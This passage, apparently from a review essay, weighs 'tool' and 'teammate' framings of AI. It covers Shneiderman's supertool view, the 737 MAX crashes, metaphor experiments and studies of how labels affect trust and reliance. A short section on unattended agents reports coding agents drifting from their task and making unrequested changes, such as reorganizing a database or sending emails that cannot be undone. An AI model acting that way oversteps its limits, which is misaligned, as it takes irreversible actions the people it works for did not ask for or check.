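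People still had work to do. On October 27, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the October result for other researchers and gave an explicit algorithm. People had also posed the problem, and only people wanted to know the answer. Shneiderman could reasonably say that curiosity and the pleasure of understanding remain human. But he had in mind people making discoveries with the help of supertools, which is a larger role than explaining a machine's discovery.

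This doesn't undermine his argument from responsibility, because a company can answer for a proof that none of its employees devised, just as it answers for a faulty product. But it does weaken one of his reasons for keeping people in control of difficult, poorly understood tasks, which is that such tasks involve creative decisions. He now has to rest more of his case on accountability and on what people want to do and learn for themselves. The proof gives little support to advocates of teaming either, since a result generated by a machine is not evidence that people and machines work well together.

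### The Patriot missiles and the Boeing 737 MAX

Shneiderman regularly cites two disasters as consequences of too much autonomy. During the Iraq War in 2003, Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three airmen. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

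In Shneiderman's account, the MCAS software relied on a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. The software's designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it, and the pilots were not trained to switch to manual control.

Nobody had presented MCAS to those pilots as a teammate, and they didn't know it was there. It didn't show them what it was doing or why, and they could neither predict it nor easily redirect it. It therefore failed every requirement that Klein and colleagues had set for machine team players in 2004. Their example of automation that hides ice on a wing is a milder version of the same fault. A teaming researcher could cite the 737 MAX as readily as Shneiderman does, and the crashes are mainly evidence against automation whose workings its users cannot see.

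MCAS does give advocates of teaming one reason for caution. They want machines to show initiative, and MCAS acted without being asked. Initiative based on one bad sensor is dangerous whether the machine is called a tool or a teammate, and more dangerous when the machine doesn't tell people what it is doing.

The Patriot is a harder case for Shneiderman's framework. The batteries had human crews with the authority to intervene, but the system classified the aircraft as enemy missiles and the crews had very little time to check. Shneiderman lists airbags and defensive weapons among the machines that may need high automation and low human control because no one has time to act, and a Patriot battery seems to belong with them. So the two dimensions alone can't distinguish an acceptable airbag from an unacceptable missile battery, or from MCAS. Shneiderman separates them by other standards, including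 extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring. These are sensible, but a designer could apply them equally well to a machine she considered a teammate.

### Agents that work unattended

The camera responds to its user within a fraction of a second. By mid-2026, according to usability expert Jakob Nielsen's site UX Tigers, companies were giving AI agents work that took several days, such as moving old software to new systems. These agents still drifted from the task, missed unstated constraints, and sometimes turned small errors into large ones, so people had to check their work.

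A machine can run unattended and still be under human control. Shneiderman counts dishwashers among his well-controlled machines, although their owners walk away from them. The owner chooses a setting, knows what will happen, and can stop the machine to add a plate. In the 2021 essay he set the condition that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, because they are responsible for the result. A coding agent left alone overnight often fails to meet this condition. A programmer who asks it to make a website faster may find in the morning that it has reorganized the database, which she did not ask it to do.

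His design principles for keeping people in control help with part of the problem:

- **Progress indicators and completion reports** tell the programmer what the agent has done, provided that the reports are accurate.
- **Reversible actions** protect her while the agent edits a copy of the code, but she can't take back an email it has sent to customers.
- **A continuous display** of the work helps only while someone is watching it.
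- **Audit trails**, which Shneiderman compares to an aircraft's flight recorder, let people find out afterwards what went wrong. They support accountability more than control.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies Shneiderman's framework to highly autonomous systems and treats high autonomy with low human control as a danger. One of its examples is a trading algorithm that destabilizes a market before any trader can react, so the trader's authority over it has no effect. Similarly, an agent running overnight may do something irreversible before anyone checks on it in the morning. A camera can combine high automation with high human control, but the designer of an overnight agent has to ensure that the agent can too, by limiting what it can do unsupervised.

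Maes's analogy of a mechanic fits these agents better than the camera analogy does. A car owner says what she wants fixed, leaves the details to the mechanic and judges the result. Cohoon (2026), writing for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, observes that people now let AI tools define an approach and make assumptions about their goals, yet remain accountable for the outcome. The mechanic analogy fails on accountability, which supports Shneiderman, because a car owner can sue a mechanic who botches the brakes, but an agent's owner can sue only its maker.

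### Whose labor is in the machine

Advait Sarkar, a computer scientist at Cambridge and University College London, objects to the vocabulary of teaming on different grounds. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023), he notes that to collaborate is to labor together, and asks whose labor the AI contributes. With ordinary software such as Photoshop, credit goes to the programmers, who are paid for making it, and to the artists, who are paid for the pictures they make with it. AI adds a third group, the people who label its training data. In one of his examples, Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour helping to build the filters for ChatGPT, and some suffered lasting harm to their mental health. Annotation jobs in India often require a university degree, but annotators who tried to move into engineering were told that they lacked the skills.

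He argues that people who call the machine a collaborator give it credit that belongs to these workers. He calls the arrangement "human-human collaboration, distanced and disguised", and prefers to describe AI as a tool or an instrument, just as a scalpel is a surgeon's tool and not a collaborator.

By this argument, calling AI a partner could be unfair to the annotators no matter how well people and AI perform together. "Tool" may not be any fairer, because in Sarkar's own account the tool model credits the toolmaker and the user, and annotators are neither. He admits that changing the word won't solve all the problems he describes, and asks anyone who still speaks of a partner to acknowledge the people whose skills the system reproduces.

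He only partly sides with Shneiderman. He asks why anyone needs a special word such as "supertool" to separate AI from a hammer, and suspects the reasons are human pride, academics' desire for grants and companies' desire for investment. He also thinks those who speak of collaboration meant well, because they were responding to predictions that machines would replace people entirely.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, has a simpler objection. In *Can AI Make the Team?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, he says that people consider a human partner's feelings, whereas only an AI's answers matter. He would treat AI as a powerful tool whose input needs careful thought. He notes that AI has influenced criminal sentences too much, while doctors have dismissed its advice too readily.

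### "Just a tool (or a supertool)"

Business has mostly favored the teammate view over the supertool view. In a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG, 76 percent of executives said they viewed AI agents more as coworkers than as tools (cited in Fortune, 2026).

Shneiderman still holds his position. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a March message to his mailing list, Shneiderman (2026) reports an exchange with Chirag Shah of the University of Washington. Shah had also criticized talk of copilots and teammates, and in *Oil and Water* (Shah, 2025) he compares human-AI collaboration to mixing the two liquids. Shneiderman wrote to him that people have goals, intentions and desires, while any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)", and that the word "agent" is the source of many misconceptions.

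Shah agreed that the machines are tools, but thought "just a tool" understated their effects. He argued that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and make it unclear who deserves credit, because companies deploy these systems as if they had agency. He thought "supertool" captured this well and wished he had used it.

Shneiderman now accepts that users may begin with a request in their own words, and he wants the software to add a panel of buttons, menus and sliders showing what else they could ask for. He noted that ChatGPT had 25 built-in styles that most users didn't know existed. He believes such a panel would lead people to take on more ambitious tasks. Shah proposed testing this with a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty text box.

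## How metaphors set expectations that a system then meets or breaks

Shneiderman's warning that talk of teammates will disappoint users assumes that a word can change how people judge software even when the software behaves the same. Researchers have tested this assumption with metaphors, short descriptions that present a system as something familiar, such as a butler or a copilot. The results support only part of the warning. An impressive description usually makes more people want to try a system, but it sometimes lowers and sometimes raises their opinion of the system once they have used it.

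### From a description to a judgment

Users usually first encounter a metaphor in a product's name or an advertisement, but its design can convey one too. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a paper on AI writing software, describes chat-style interfaces and streaming text as part of an "agent" metaphor because they simulate an exchange with another person.

The user then forms expectations. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) sort these by competence and warmth, the two qualities by which people mainly judge one another, according to a leading theory in social psychology. Someone who hears that a program is like a toddler expects it to be warm but not very competent. After the system performs, the user judges it, and the gap between expectation and performance affects the judgment.

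When a system differs from what people expected, their judgment of it can shift in two directions. Their judgment moves toward the expectation if they adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected (assimilation), and away from it if they notice the difference and exaggerate it (contrast).

Suppose a group of pilots uses a route planner without reading a description of it, then rates it 3 out of 5. A second group uses the same planner after reading that it works like an expert, and a third after reading that it works like a trainee.

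| Hypothetical rating, 1 to 5 | "Expert" | "Trainee" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected before use | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| After use, with assimilation | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| After use, with contrast | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The formula J = P + k(E − P) gives all four of the later ratings, where P is the rating without any description, E is the expectation and J is the final judgment. A positive k means assimilation and a negative k means contrast; the table uses 1/3 and −1/3. A company gains by overselling its planner if k is positive and by underselling it if k is negative.

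### A toddler that books flights

Khadpe and colleagues asked people to plan a vacation with a chatbot. Participants had to compare trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris and choose a hotel and two flights. Beforehand, most of them read one sentence saying that the bot was "modeled after" a particular kind of person, while a control group read no metaphor. A "trained professional travel assistant" suggested high competence and high warmth, a "shrewd travel executive" high competence and low warmth, a "toddler" low competence and high warmth, and an "inexperienced teenager" low competence and low warmth.

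Khadpe and colleagues used a Wizard of Oz design, in which a person plays the part of the system. Five customer-service workers typed the chatbot's replies using a small database of hotels and flights, and said they did not have the information when a question went beyond it. They kept their messages emotionally neutral and did not know which description of the chatbot each participant had read. This let the researchers change the metaphor while the chatbot's performance stayed much the same.

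The first study analyzed 140 people recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, after excluding 13 who suspected that a human was replying.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to continue using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

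People who had expected less gave higher usability ratings after using the system, a contrast effect. Dividing the gap in those ratings by the gap in expectations gives a k of about −0.6.

By contrast, people who read a warm metaphor wanted to cooperate more (4.23 against 3.85), wrote more words and spent about four minutes longer with the bot. But they were no more willing to continue using it, and afterwards they rated it only slightly warmer than the other group did, a difference that could be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues treat these results as partial support for assimilation.

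They explain the effect of competence by saying that people forgive fewer mistakes in a system they expect to be capable. Their figures suggest a milder effect, because usability ratings rose after use in both groups, including from 3.10 to 3.58 among those who had read an impressive description. On average, these people were also pleasantly surprised, though less than the other group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that low expectations lead people to rate a system more favorably. It is weaker evidence for Shneiderman's prediction that high expectations end in disappointment, because every participant dealt with a capable human being.

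A second study, with 120 participants, compared five warm metaphors of increasing competence and a group with no metaphor. Intention to continue averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. Only the toddler's score differed reliably from the others. People who had read no metaphor judged the bot about as competent as a recent graduate, so describing it accurately was hardly better than overselling it a little. The benefit came from greatly understating the bot's competence, which few companies would choose to do in their advertising.

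### Attracting users and satisfying them

Khadpe and colleagues then showed the four original descriptions to 80 new people, who did not use the bot, and asked how likely they were to try it. The trained professional scored 3.35, the shrewd executive 2.55, the toddler 1.63 and the teenager 1.38. The toddler metaphor ranked third here, although it had produced the most willing users earlier.

The reversal makes sense because people use the description differently before and after they try a system. Beforehand, it is their only evidence of quality, so they don't want to book a flight with a system described as a toddler. Afterwards, they have their own evidence, which they compare with what the description led them to expect.

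A company also has to consider both how many people try its product and how many of them stay. Suppose 1,000 people see each advertisement. If 400 try the "professional" and half of them stay, the company keeps 200 users. If 100 try the "toddler" and 80 stay, it keeps 80. A modest metaphor can therefore retain a larger share of the people who try the product but leave the company with fewer users.

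This may be why companies rarely choose one. *Imposing AI* (2025) lists products with names such as Copilot, Companion and Assistant, and argues that the assistant metaphor spreads unrealistic expectations to encourage adoption. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting users with a competent metaphor, then lowering their expectations at the start of the conversation, for example by having the bot say that it is still learning. They did not test this, and a customer who had already paid might reasonably feel cheated. They also suggest introducing the bot as a trainee that will become a professional, which is at least honest if the software does improve.

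In military work, the buyer and the user are different people. Air Force officials choose the software that flies a drone, and an ambitious name may help a vendor win them over. The pilot then compares that name with how the software performs in flight. The Air Force's license terms give vendors a reason to please both officials and pilots.

### A dog, a book and a god

Metaphors also affect how work feels. Jung, Qiu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Great Chain of Agents* with 341 people doing small paid tasks online. A chatbot asked them either to classify the shapes of birds' beaks or to look up a bird's place in the animal kingdom on Wikipedia. The chatbot either had no persona or presented itself, with a matching picture and script, as God, a trained professional, a dog, an avocado or a book. These personas span the Great Chain of Being, an old ranking from God down to lifeless objects.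 The researchers chose metaphors that people saw as warm and competent, though they did not check this for God.

Workers enjoyed the task less with the book than with the dog, the professional or the plain chatbot, which had no persona. But they found it less demanding with the book than with God, the professional or the avocado. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, workers classifying beaks averaged 17.5 with the book, 22.7 with the plain chatbot and 38.3 with God. God also scored lower than the plain chatbot on usability. The human professional had no significant advantage over the plain chatbot on any measure, and none of the metaphors significantly changed trust, accuracy or speed.

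Jung and colleagues suggest that the God persona raised expectations that a simple chatbot could not meet, and that workers who value their independence disliked taking orders from it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it didn't measure expectations beforehand and each persona spoke differently. The dog said "woof", while God introduced itself as "the lord thy god". The effects come from the whole persona, whereas Khadpe and colleagues changed only a single sentence.

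A single metaphor may also fit only some of what a system does. In *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces*, Desai, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people how formal and dominant a voice system should be in different situations, and compared the answers with ratings of 20 metaphors. A genie came closest for commands, the computer from *Star Trek* for finding information, an admirer for small talk, and a search engine for recovering from errors. The familiar "assistant" was not the best match for any of these situations.

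In a second study, 91 people listened to recordings of a system that switched among these four styles and of one that answered as Google Assistant did. They found the switching system more enjoyable (5.29 against 4.79 on a seven-point scale) and were somewhat more willing to adopt it, but rated the two about equally for trust and intelligence. Some called the switching system wordy or forced. Nobody used either system, so the study measured first impressions and can't show what happens when a system's performance breaks an expectation.

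### Language models and the opposite result

Khadpe and colleagues used hidden humans partly so that their findings would still apply as AI improved. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an experiment with real language models, gives reason to doubt that they do. People read a description that oversold a model, undersold it or matched its real quality. Before using it, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average and the undersold group at 4.79. Everyone then completed three tasks with the model.

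People raised their opinion of the model if the description had undersold it and lowered it if the description had oversold it, and the further off the description was, the more their opinion changed. But three tasks did not close the gap. In the formula's terms, k was positive, so the result was assimilation on competence, where the travel chatbot had produced contrast. People who used chatbots often were just as susceptible as others.

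The two results may be compatible. Users can easily see that a system described as a toddler has found a hotel with a spa, which is far beyond a real toddler. The quality of a language model's answer is often harder to judge, so the description can influence the judgment. If so, contrast should appear when the gap between description and performance is large and obvious, and assimilation when it is small or hard to check. This would also explain why only the toddler stood out in the second travel study. However, no experiment here varied the difficulty of checking, and the two results also came from different measures.

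Expectations may matter less in ordinary use than in experiments designed around them. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) examined people searching for information through chat. The more often the system exceeded their expectations, the more satisfied they tended to be, but the correlation was only 0.17. The effects found in older chatbot studies may also have weakened as people got used to chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated an earlier study of chatbots with a humanlike conversational style and found generally smaller effects.

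Khadpe and colleagues left it to later researchers to vary how competent and warm the system really is. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) did this with a language model. Raising the model's competence from minimal to medium increased perceived competence by about 2.5 points, and raising it further to the maximum added only 0.5. More competent behavior also made the model seem warmer. Designers may therefore be able to make a machine somewhat more likable by making it work properly, without giving it a friendly persona. A full test of the mechanism would vary both the system's description and its behavior.

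### What people expect of a teammate and of a tool

"Teammate" suggests warmth, competence, initiative and mutual support. A programmer who thinks of a coding agent as a teammate may expect it to mention that a colleague's change will break tomorrow's release. If the agent fixes the bug she gave it and stops, it has done everything she would ask of a tool, but she may feel let down. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) reports a similar gap. Developers valued the breadth of their agents' knowledge, but noticed that the agents did not learn and improve on the job the way they would expect even a junior developer to.

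People seem to keep their expectations of machines even when a machine plays a human role. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people discussed ethical questions with language-model agents that played characters with their own backgrounds. Participants wanted both personal insight from each character and accurate statements backed by references. One explained that human partners could be unsure and learn together, while an AI should get things right. Another lost trust in an agent that suggested putting an LED in a contact lens. A machine teammate may therefore have to meet both sets of expectations, and a mistake that people would forgive in a colleague can count against it.

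People expect a tool to be predictable, as a calculator is when it gives the same answer to the same sum. But a language model may give different answers to the same question, and a system that learns from its users changes as they work with it. A person who thinks of such a system as a calculator may not check its arithmetic, or may be surprised when an update changes how it behaves. She may also ask too little of it, because she wouldn't think to ask a calculator what is wrong with her plan.

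Many users have a metaphor for AI before a company supplies one. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected about 12,000 metaphors from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. About 10 percent compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and 8 percent to an assistant or employee. "Teammate" was not among the 20 main groups the researchers identified. But the metaphors became warmer and more humanlike over the period, while the competence they implied fell slightly. The public may therefore be growing more receptive to "teammate".

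Researchers have tested whether metaphors set expectations that a system then meets or breaks, but what people expect of a "tool" or a "teammate" in particular remains mostly conjecture. Khadpe and colleagues varied implied competence and warmth, but did not measure initiative or predictability. Experiments on the word "teammate" have mainly measured trust and reliance. "Tool" has received some attention. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compared videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and looked at people's beliefs about the models' minds and reliance on their answers. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review, still lists how people form and revise expectations of an AI teammate as a subject for future research.

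A fairly simple experiment could test whether people judge a program by contrast with what its label led them to expect. Experimenters would describe the same program as a teammate to half the participants and as a tool to the rest. In each half, the program would volunteer warnings to some people and not to others. If people do judge this way, the lack of warnings should lower their opinion of the "teammate" more than of the "tool". A second experiment could vary whether the program's answers are consistent, and there inconsistency should lower opinions of the "tool" more.

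### The sidekick

If "tool" and "teammate" both raise the wrong expectations, a third metaphor might do better. In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) call the debate "quite sterile" for people who have to build systems, and propose the sidekick instead. In fiction, a sidekick does some of the hero's work, makes the rest easier, anticipates what the hero needs, and stays out of the way. Their examples include Batman's butler, Alfred, and Han Solo's copilot, Chewbacca.

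They drew six design principles from more than a dozen of their projects, and chose them by a vote among the team members. A sidekick should:

- take over work that does not need a human brain;
- fit the user's way of working, and let the user turn its help off;
- be open about what it does and keep within its limits;
- collect feedback and learn from it;
- prefer a simple display to a clever one;
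- show each user what suits that person and task.

Three defense prototypes show what this means in practice. ALFRED searches and summarizes documents for Army intelligence analysts. It works in the background and learns from which documents the analysts mark for later. CHEWBACCA displays repair instructions in a junior Navy mechanic's augmented-reality glasses. MAVERICK helps missile-defense analysts find patterns in large amounts of simulation data.

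The sidekick metaphor has some advantages. A sidekick is friendly and clearly subordinate, so nobody needs to explain, as the National Academies' committee did for "teammate", that the word does not imply equal authority. "Sidekick" also suggests a more active role than "tool" does. But people would still expect a sidekick to anticipate their needs, which the synthetic pilot in the Mesa experiments could not do. ALFRED attempts this only in a narrow sense, by recommending documents for the analyst's current and later work.

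The word "sidekick" is also vague, because it covers different kinds of helper. Bruni and colleagues' examples include Hermione Granger, who often knows more than Harry Potter and tells him so, and a butler valued for discretion. A mechanic who expects the software to behave like Hermione may take its silence as a sign that the repair is going well. But if the designers had a butler in mind, the software might be silent only because it was designed not to interrupt.

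Bruni and colleagues report no measurements of what users expected from the prototypes or how satisfied they were, and leave a comparison with other design frameworks to future work. They have applied the idea only to one person working with one machine under pressure. They also have a commercial interest in it, since "Sidekick" is a trademark of Aptima, where two of the three work. For now the metaphor is probably more useful to engineers than to users. For example, the preference for simplicity led the ALFRED team to limit its display to four types of data, which can benefit analysts who don't know the metaphor.

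## What calling a machine a teammate does to trust and reliance

Researchers who study the effects of calling a machine a teammate measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Mind perception* is how far people attribute agency (planning, choosing) and experience (feeling) to the machine. *Stated trust* is how dependable or well-meaning they rate it on a questionnaire. *Willingness to use* is whether they say they would work with it. *Reliance* is what they do, such as following its advice, copying its text or letting it act unchecked. Reliance may not match how people feel about the machine. For example, a mechanic can dislike a repair program and still do whatever it recommends.

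People can attribute more mental capacities to a machine and still trust it less. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 470 Americans watched either a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. They then rated how much such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale), but they trusted the models' output less than people who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

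Trust can also change while performance hardly does. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report to the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. Software identified each target as friend or enemy, and the student could accept its answer or look at a photograph first. For some students, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time. Those who knew each drone's accuracy and received feedback rightly trusted the faulty one less. Yet they identified targets only slightly better than students who had neither and trusted all four drones about equally.

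### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, an experimenter asks for an answer, shows the machine's advice, and asks again. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for scoring the results:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects after receiving good advice.
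- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first answers that a person keeps after receiving bad advice.

Suppose two analysts each classify 100 vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy, using software that one has heard described as a tool and the other as a teammate. Each analyst gets 60 right at first, and the software gets 80 right. The software agrees with each analyst on 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones. They disagree on the other 40, where the software is right 30 times and the analyst 10 times.

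| Invented results | "Tool" | "Teammate" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected by good advice | 15 of 30 (50%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Right first answers kept against bad advice | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Disagreements in which the analyst gave way | 17 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Right answers at the end | 73 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

The second analyst ends up more accurate, but only because the software is usually right. She accepts 80 percent of its good corrections and 70 percent of its bad ones, so she barely distinguishes between them. The first analyst accepts 50 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad. If the software had been right in only half of the 40 disagreements, the first analyst would have got 26 right with the same habits, and the second 22. An experimenter who counted only how often people accepted advice would find that the word "teammate" increased reliance,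 but would miss that it made people worse at telling good corrections from bad ones.

### "What's in a Name?"

*What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026), published in the journal Human Factors in June, is the most detailed study of how the word "teammate" affects mind perception and acceptance. It combines a survey with two experiments.

The survey covered 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Each chose one AI system they worked with, rated separately how far they considered it a tool, a support and a teammate, and answered questions about its mind. Seeing the system as a teammate was associated with attributing more agency and experience to it than seeing it as a tool was. Employees who attributed more agency to it found it more useful and easier to use. Those who attributed more experience to it had more "affective" trust in it, meaning trust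 based on a belief that the other party cares. The survey can't show which came first. An employee may see a system as a teammate because it has already proved useful.

In the first experiment, 485 students read about a newcomer to their team, who was either a person or an AI and was called either a "teammate" or a "support". Students rated the AI lower than the person on agency (4.52 against 5.87 on a seven-point scale) and much lower on experience (2.65 against 5.91). The AI's agency rating was 4.68 when it was called a "teammate" and 4.35 when it was called a "support", a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). The label had no reliable effect on perceived experience. It also didn't affect ratings of the human newcomer, perhaps because people already assume that a person can plan and feel.

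The second experiment compared "teammate" with "tool" and used only an AI newcomer. Among its 505 students, the "teammate" label raised the newcomer's perceived agency and perceived experience. The label also influenced acceptance in two opposing ways.

| Effect of "teammate" compared with "tool" | Through perceived agency | Direct effect | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
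| Expected ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact with it | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

The first column shows the indirect effect, in which the word "teammate" led students to credit the AI with more ability to plan and choose, and students who credited it with more of this ability expected it to be more useful. The direct effect holds mind perception constant. Among students who thought the AI had the same kind of mind, those who had read "teammate" tended to expect it to be less useful, by 0.27 points on the rating scale. Statisticians call this pattern of opposing effects inconsistent mediation. The effects partly cancel out, so a researcher who ignored mind perception could miss both, and two of the three simple correlations between the label and acceptance were not significant. The last column of the table adds the two coefficients and leaves out any effect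 through perceived experience.

The researchers could randomly assign the label but not perceived agency. Students who already liked AI may have rated it highly on both agency and usefulness. That would exaggerate the positive chain and, because the parts must add up to the same total, make the direct effect look more negative than it was. The overall effect of the label is safer to interpret, and it shows no sign that "teammate" made these students more eager to use the AI.

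Similarly, calling the AI a "teammate" raised trust in its competence through perceived agency (+0.15) and affective trust through perceived experience (+0.13). Harris-Watson and colleagues did not find the negative effects consistently across their studies. They suspect that these effects come from feelings of threat or job insecurity, but they measured neither. They suggest "support" as a safer label for today's systems, but neither experiment compared "support" with "tool", so this advice depends on comparing results from different groups of students.

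### When people reject the label

Calling an AI a teammate may not persuade people that it is one. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) had 217 people imagine a day's work in recruiting or science. For about 150 of them, the day included working with an AI that the text presented as either a tool or a teammate. These participants then rated the AI from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The "tool" group gave an average rating of 28 and the "teammate" group 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

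People who did see the AI as a teammate reported much more team cohesion, but the questionnaires used to measure the two overlap. One asked whether people saw the AI as a teammate, with statements such as "The AI and I together form a social unit", and the other measured cohesion with statements such as "I have a good relationship with the AI". A strong correlation between answers to such similar statements is weak evidence of what a manager would gain by changing the label.

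Calling an AI a teammate can also make people worry about their jobs. *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) examined how people respond to an AI before working with it. Calling the AI a tool slightly increased their sense of job security and their readiness to adopt it. People generally felt less secure in their jobs when the AI had more responsibility, though endorsements from coworkers and people's own past experience reduced this effect. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the word "teammate" can cause discomfort.

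A later experiment by Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta had the opposite result. The 778 participants worked in real time with a commercial language model. Those who had heard it described as a teammate trusted it more and wrote to it in a more positive tone than those who had heard it described as a tool. Perhaps the label is more convincing when the machine can hold a conversation, or less threatening once people have worked with it, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

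### From opinions to behavior

Much of this evidence concerns machines that participants only imagined. The 990 students in the two *What's in a Name?* experiments rated an imaginary machine or, in some cases, an imaginary person, and Hoffmann's 217 participants also imagined the machine. In *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020), nearly 2,000 Americans identified less with a hypothetical work team if it included a robot. Far less evidence concerns behavior. Three experiments, with 56, 60 and 813 participants, varied a team or employee label and recorded how people then worked, but none reported both reliance ratios.

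Students who read about an imaginary AI teammate for course credit also risk no money by trusting it, and the amount at risk can affect how much people rely on a partner. In another of Shaw's experiments, 30 people each received $50 and defended an area alongside an automated partner. Those who could lose $40 took over the partner's work more often than those who could lose $10.

In the oldest and smallest of the three behavioral experiments, Nass and colleagues had 56 students rank 12 objects, such as a flashlight and a compass, by their value for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views with a computer and ranked the objects again. The researchers told some students that they were on the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer", and told others that they were individuals. Separately, the researchers told some students that they and the computer would receive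 the same evaluation.

The team name had no significant effect on any of the seven measures, whereas the shared evaluation affected all seven. Students who expected to be judged together with the computer felt more like part of a team, thought its information was better even though everyone received the same information, and moved their rankings closer to the computer's. The computer generated its ranking by applying a formula to the student's, for example placing fifth whatever the student had placed second. Moving toward that ranking shows that the computer influenced the students, but not that they relied on it appropriately.

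### Labels and preparation

Walliser, Shaw and others published two experiments in 2019 that help to separate the effect of calling a machine a teammate from the effect of preparing people for teamwork. In the first, 60 people played a Navy training game in which they defended ships from missiles with a partner they believed to be human or autonomous. The experimenters told half of them to treat the partner as a teammate and half to treat it as a tool they could direct or bypass. The teammate instructions raised six of ten ratings, including trust and cohesion, but did not improve game scores.

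In the second experiment, another 60 people prepared either by setting goals and clarifying roles with their partner or by playing a cooperative version of Tetris with it. Those who set goals gave higher ratings on nine of the ten measures and scored higher in the game.

Shaw concludes that better social relations between people and machines can improve performance. But the Tetris group also spent time cooperating with the partner, so the comparison suggests a more practical explanation. Discussing who will do what before the missiles arrive probably helps whether or not people think of the partner as a colleague. A builder of supertools could include the same exercise in a training course.

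Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, instead varied whether participants were told their partner was an AI or another person. The partner was always an AI, and participants worked with it to solve chess puzzles and design trusses, the frameworks that hold up roofs and bridges. They accepted its decisions more often when they thought it was an AI, but their beliefs about its identity did not significantly affect the team's results, which depended on how good the partner was. No partner was presented as a tool, so the study compares how people treat AI and human teammates but doesn't show whether the word "teammate" has an effect.

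### Checking an AI employee's work

The largest behavioral experiment used the label "employee", which is close to "teammate" but also implies a subordinate. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Thirty-one percent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts.

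In the experiment, 813 of the managers had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Everyone got the same documents, but some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, others that the drafts came from an AI employee named ALEX-3, and others that they came from a human employee named Alex. Across all the managers, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome.

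Among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their org charts, however, those who thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts scored about 7 percentage points lower (16 percent in relative terms) on a combined measure of accuracy than those who thought a tool had. They were also 22 points more likely to ask for additional review, and they held themselves less accountable. The human label caused no comparable decline in accuracy.

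The accuracy measure combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their objections that were correct, and both fell. This suggests that the managers read less carefully, since trusting ALEX-3 more would explain fewer objections but not necessarily worse ones. The extra requests for review are harder to judge, because the experiment paid managers for requesting help when they had missed most of the errors.

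If 23 percent of the 813 managers worked in such organizations, each group had only about 60 of them, which is a reason for caution. The descriptions also differed in more than the label, since managers had "recently started using" the tool but had supervised ALEX-3 for six months. Some managers may have checked the tool's work more closely because it was new. BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article by some of the same researchers, reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors but omits that the effect was limited to a subgroup.

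This is the closest the evidence comes to a workplace test, but the managers were checking invented documents for an invented company. In a field test, an employer would randomly vary the label it gave a system its staff already used, then count the mistakes staff caught over several months.

### Other descriptions that change reliance

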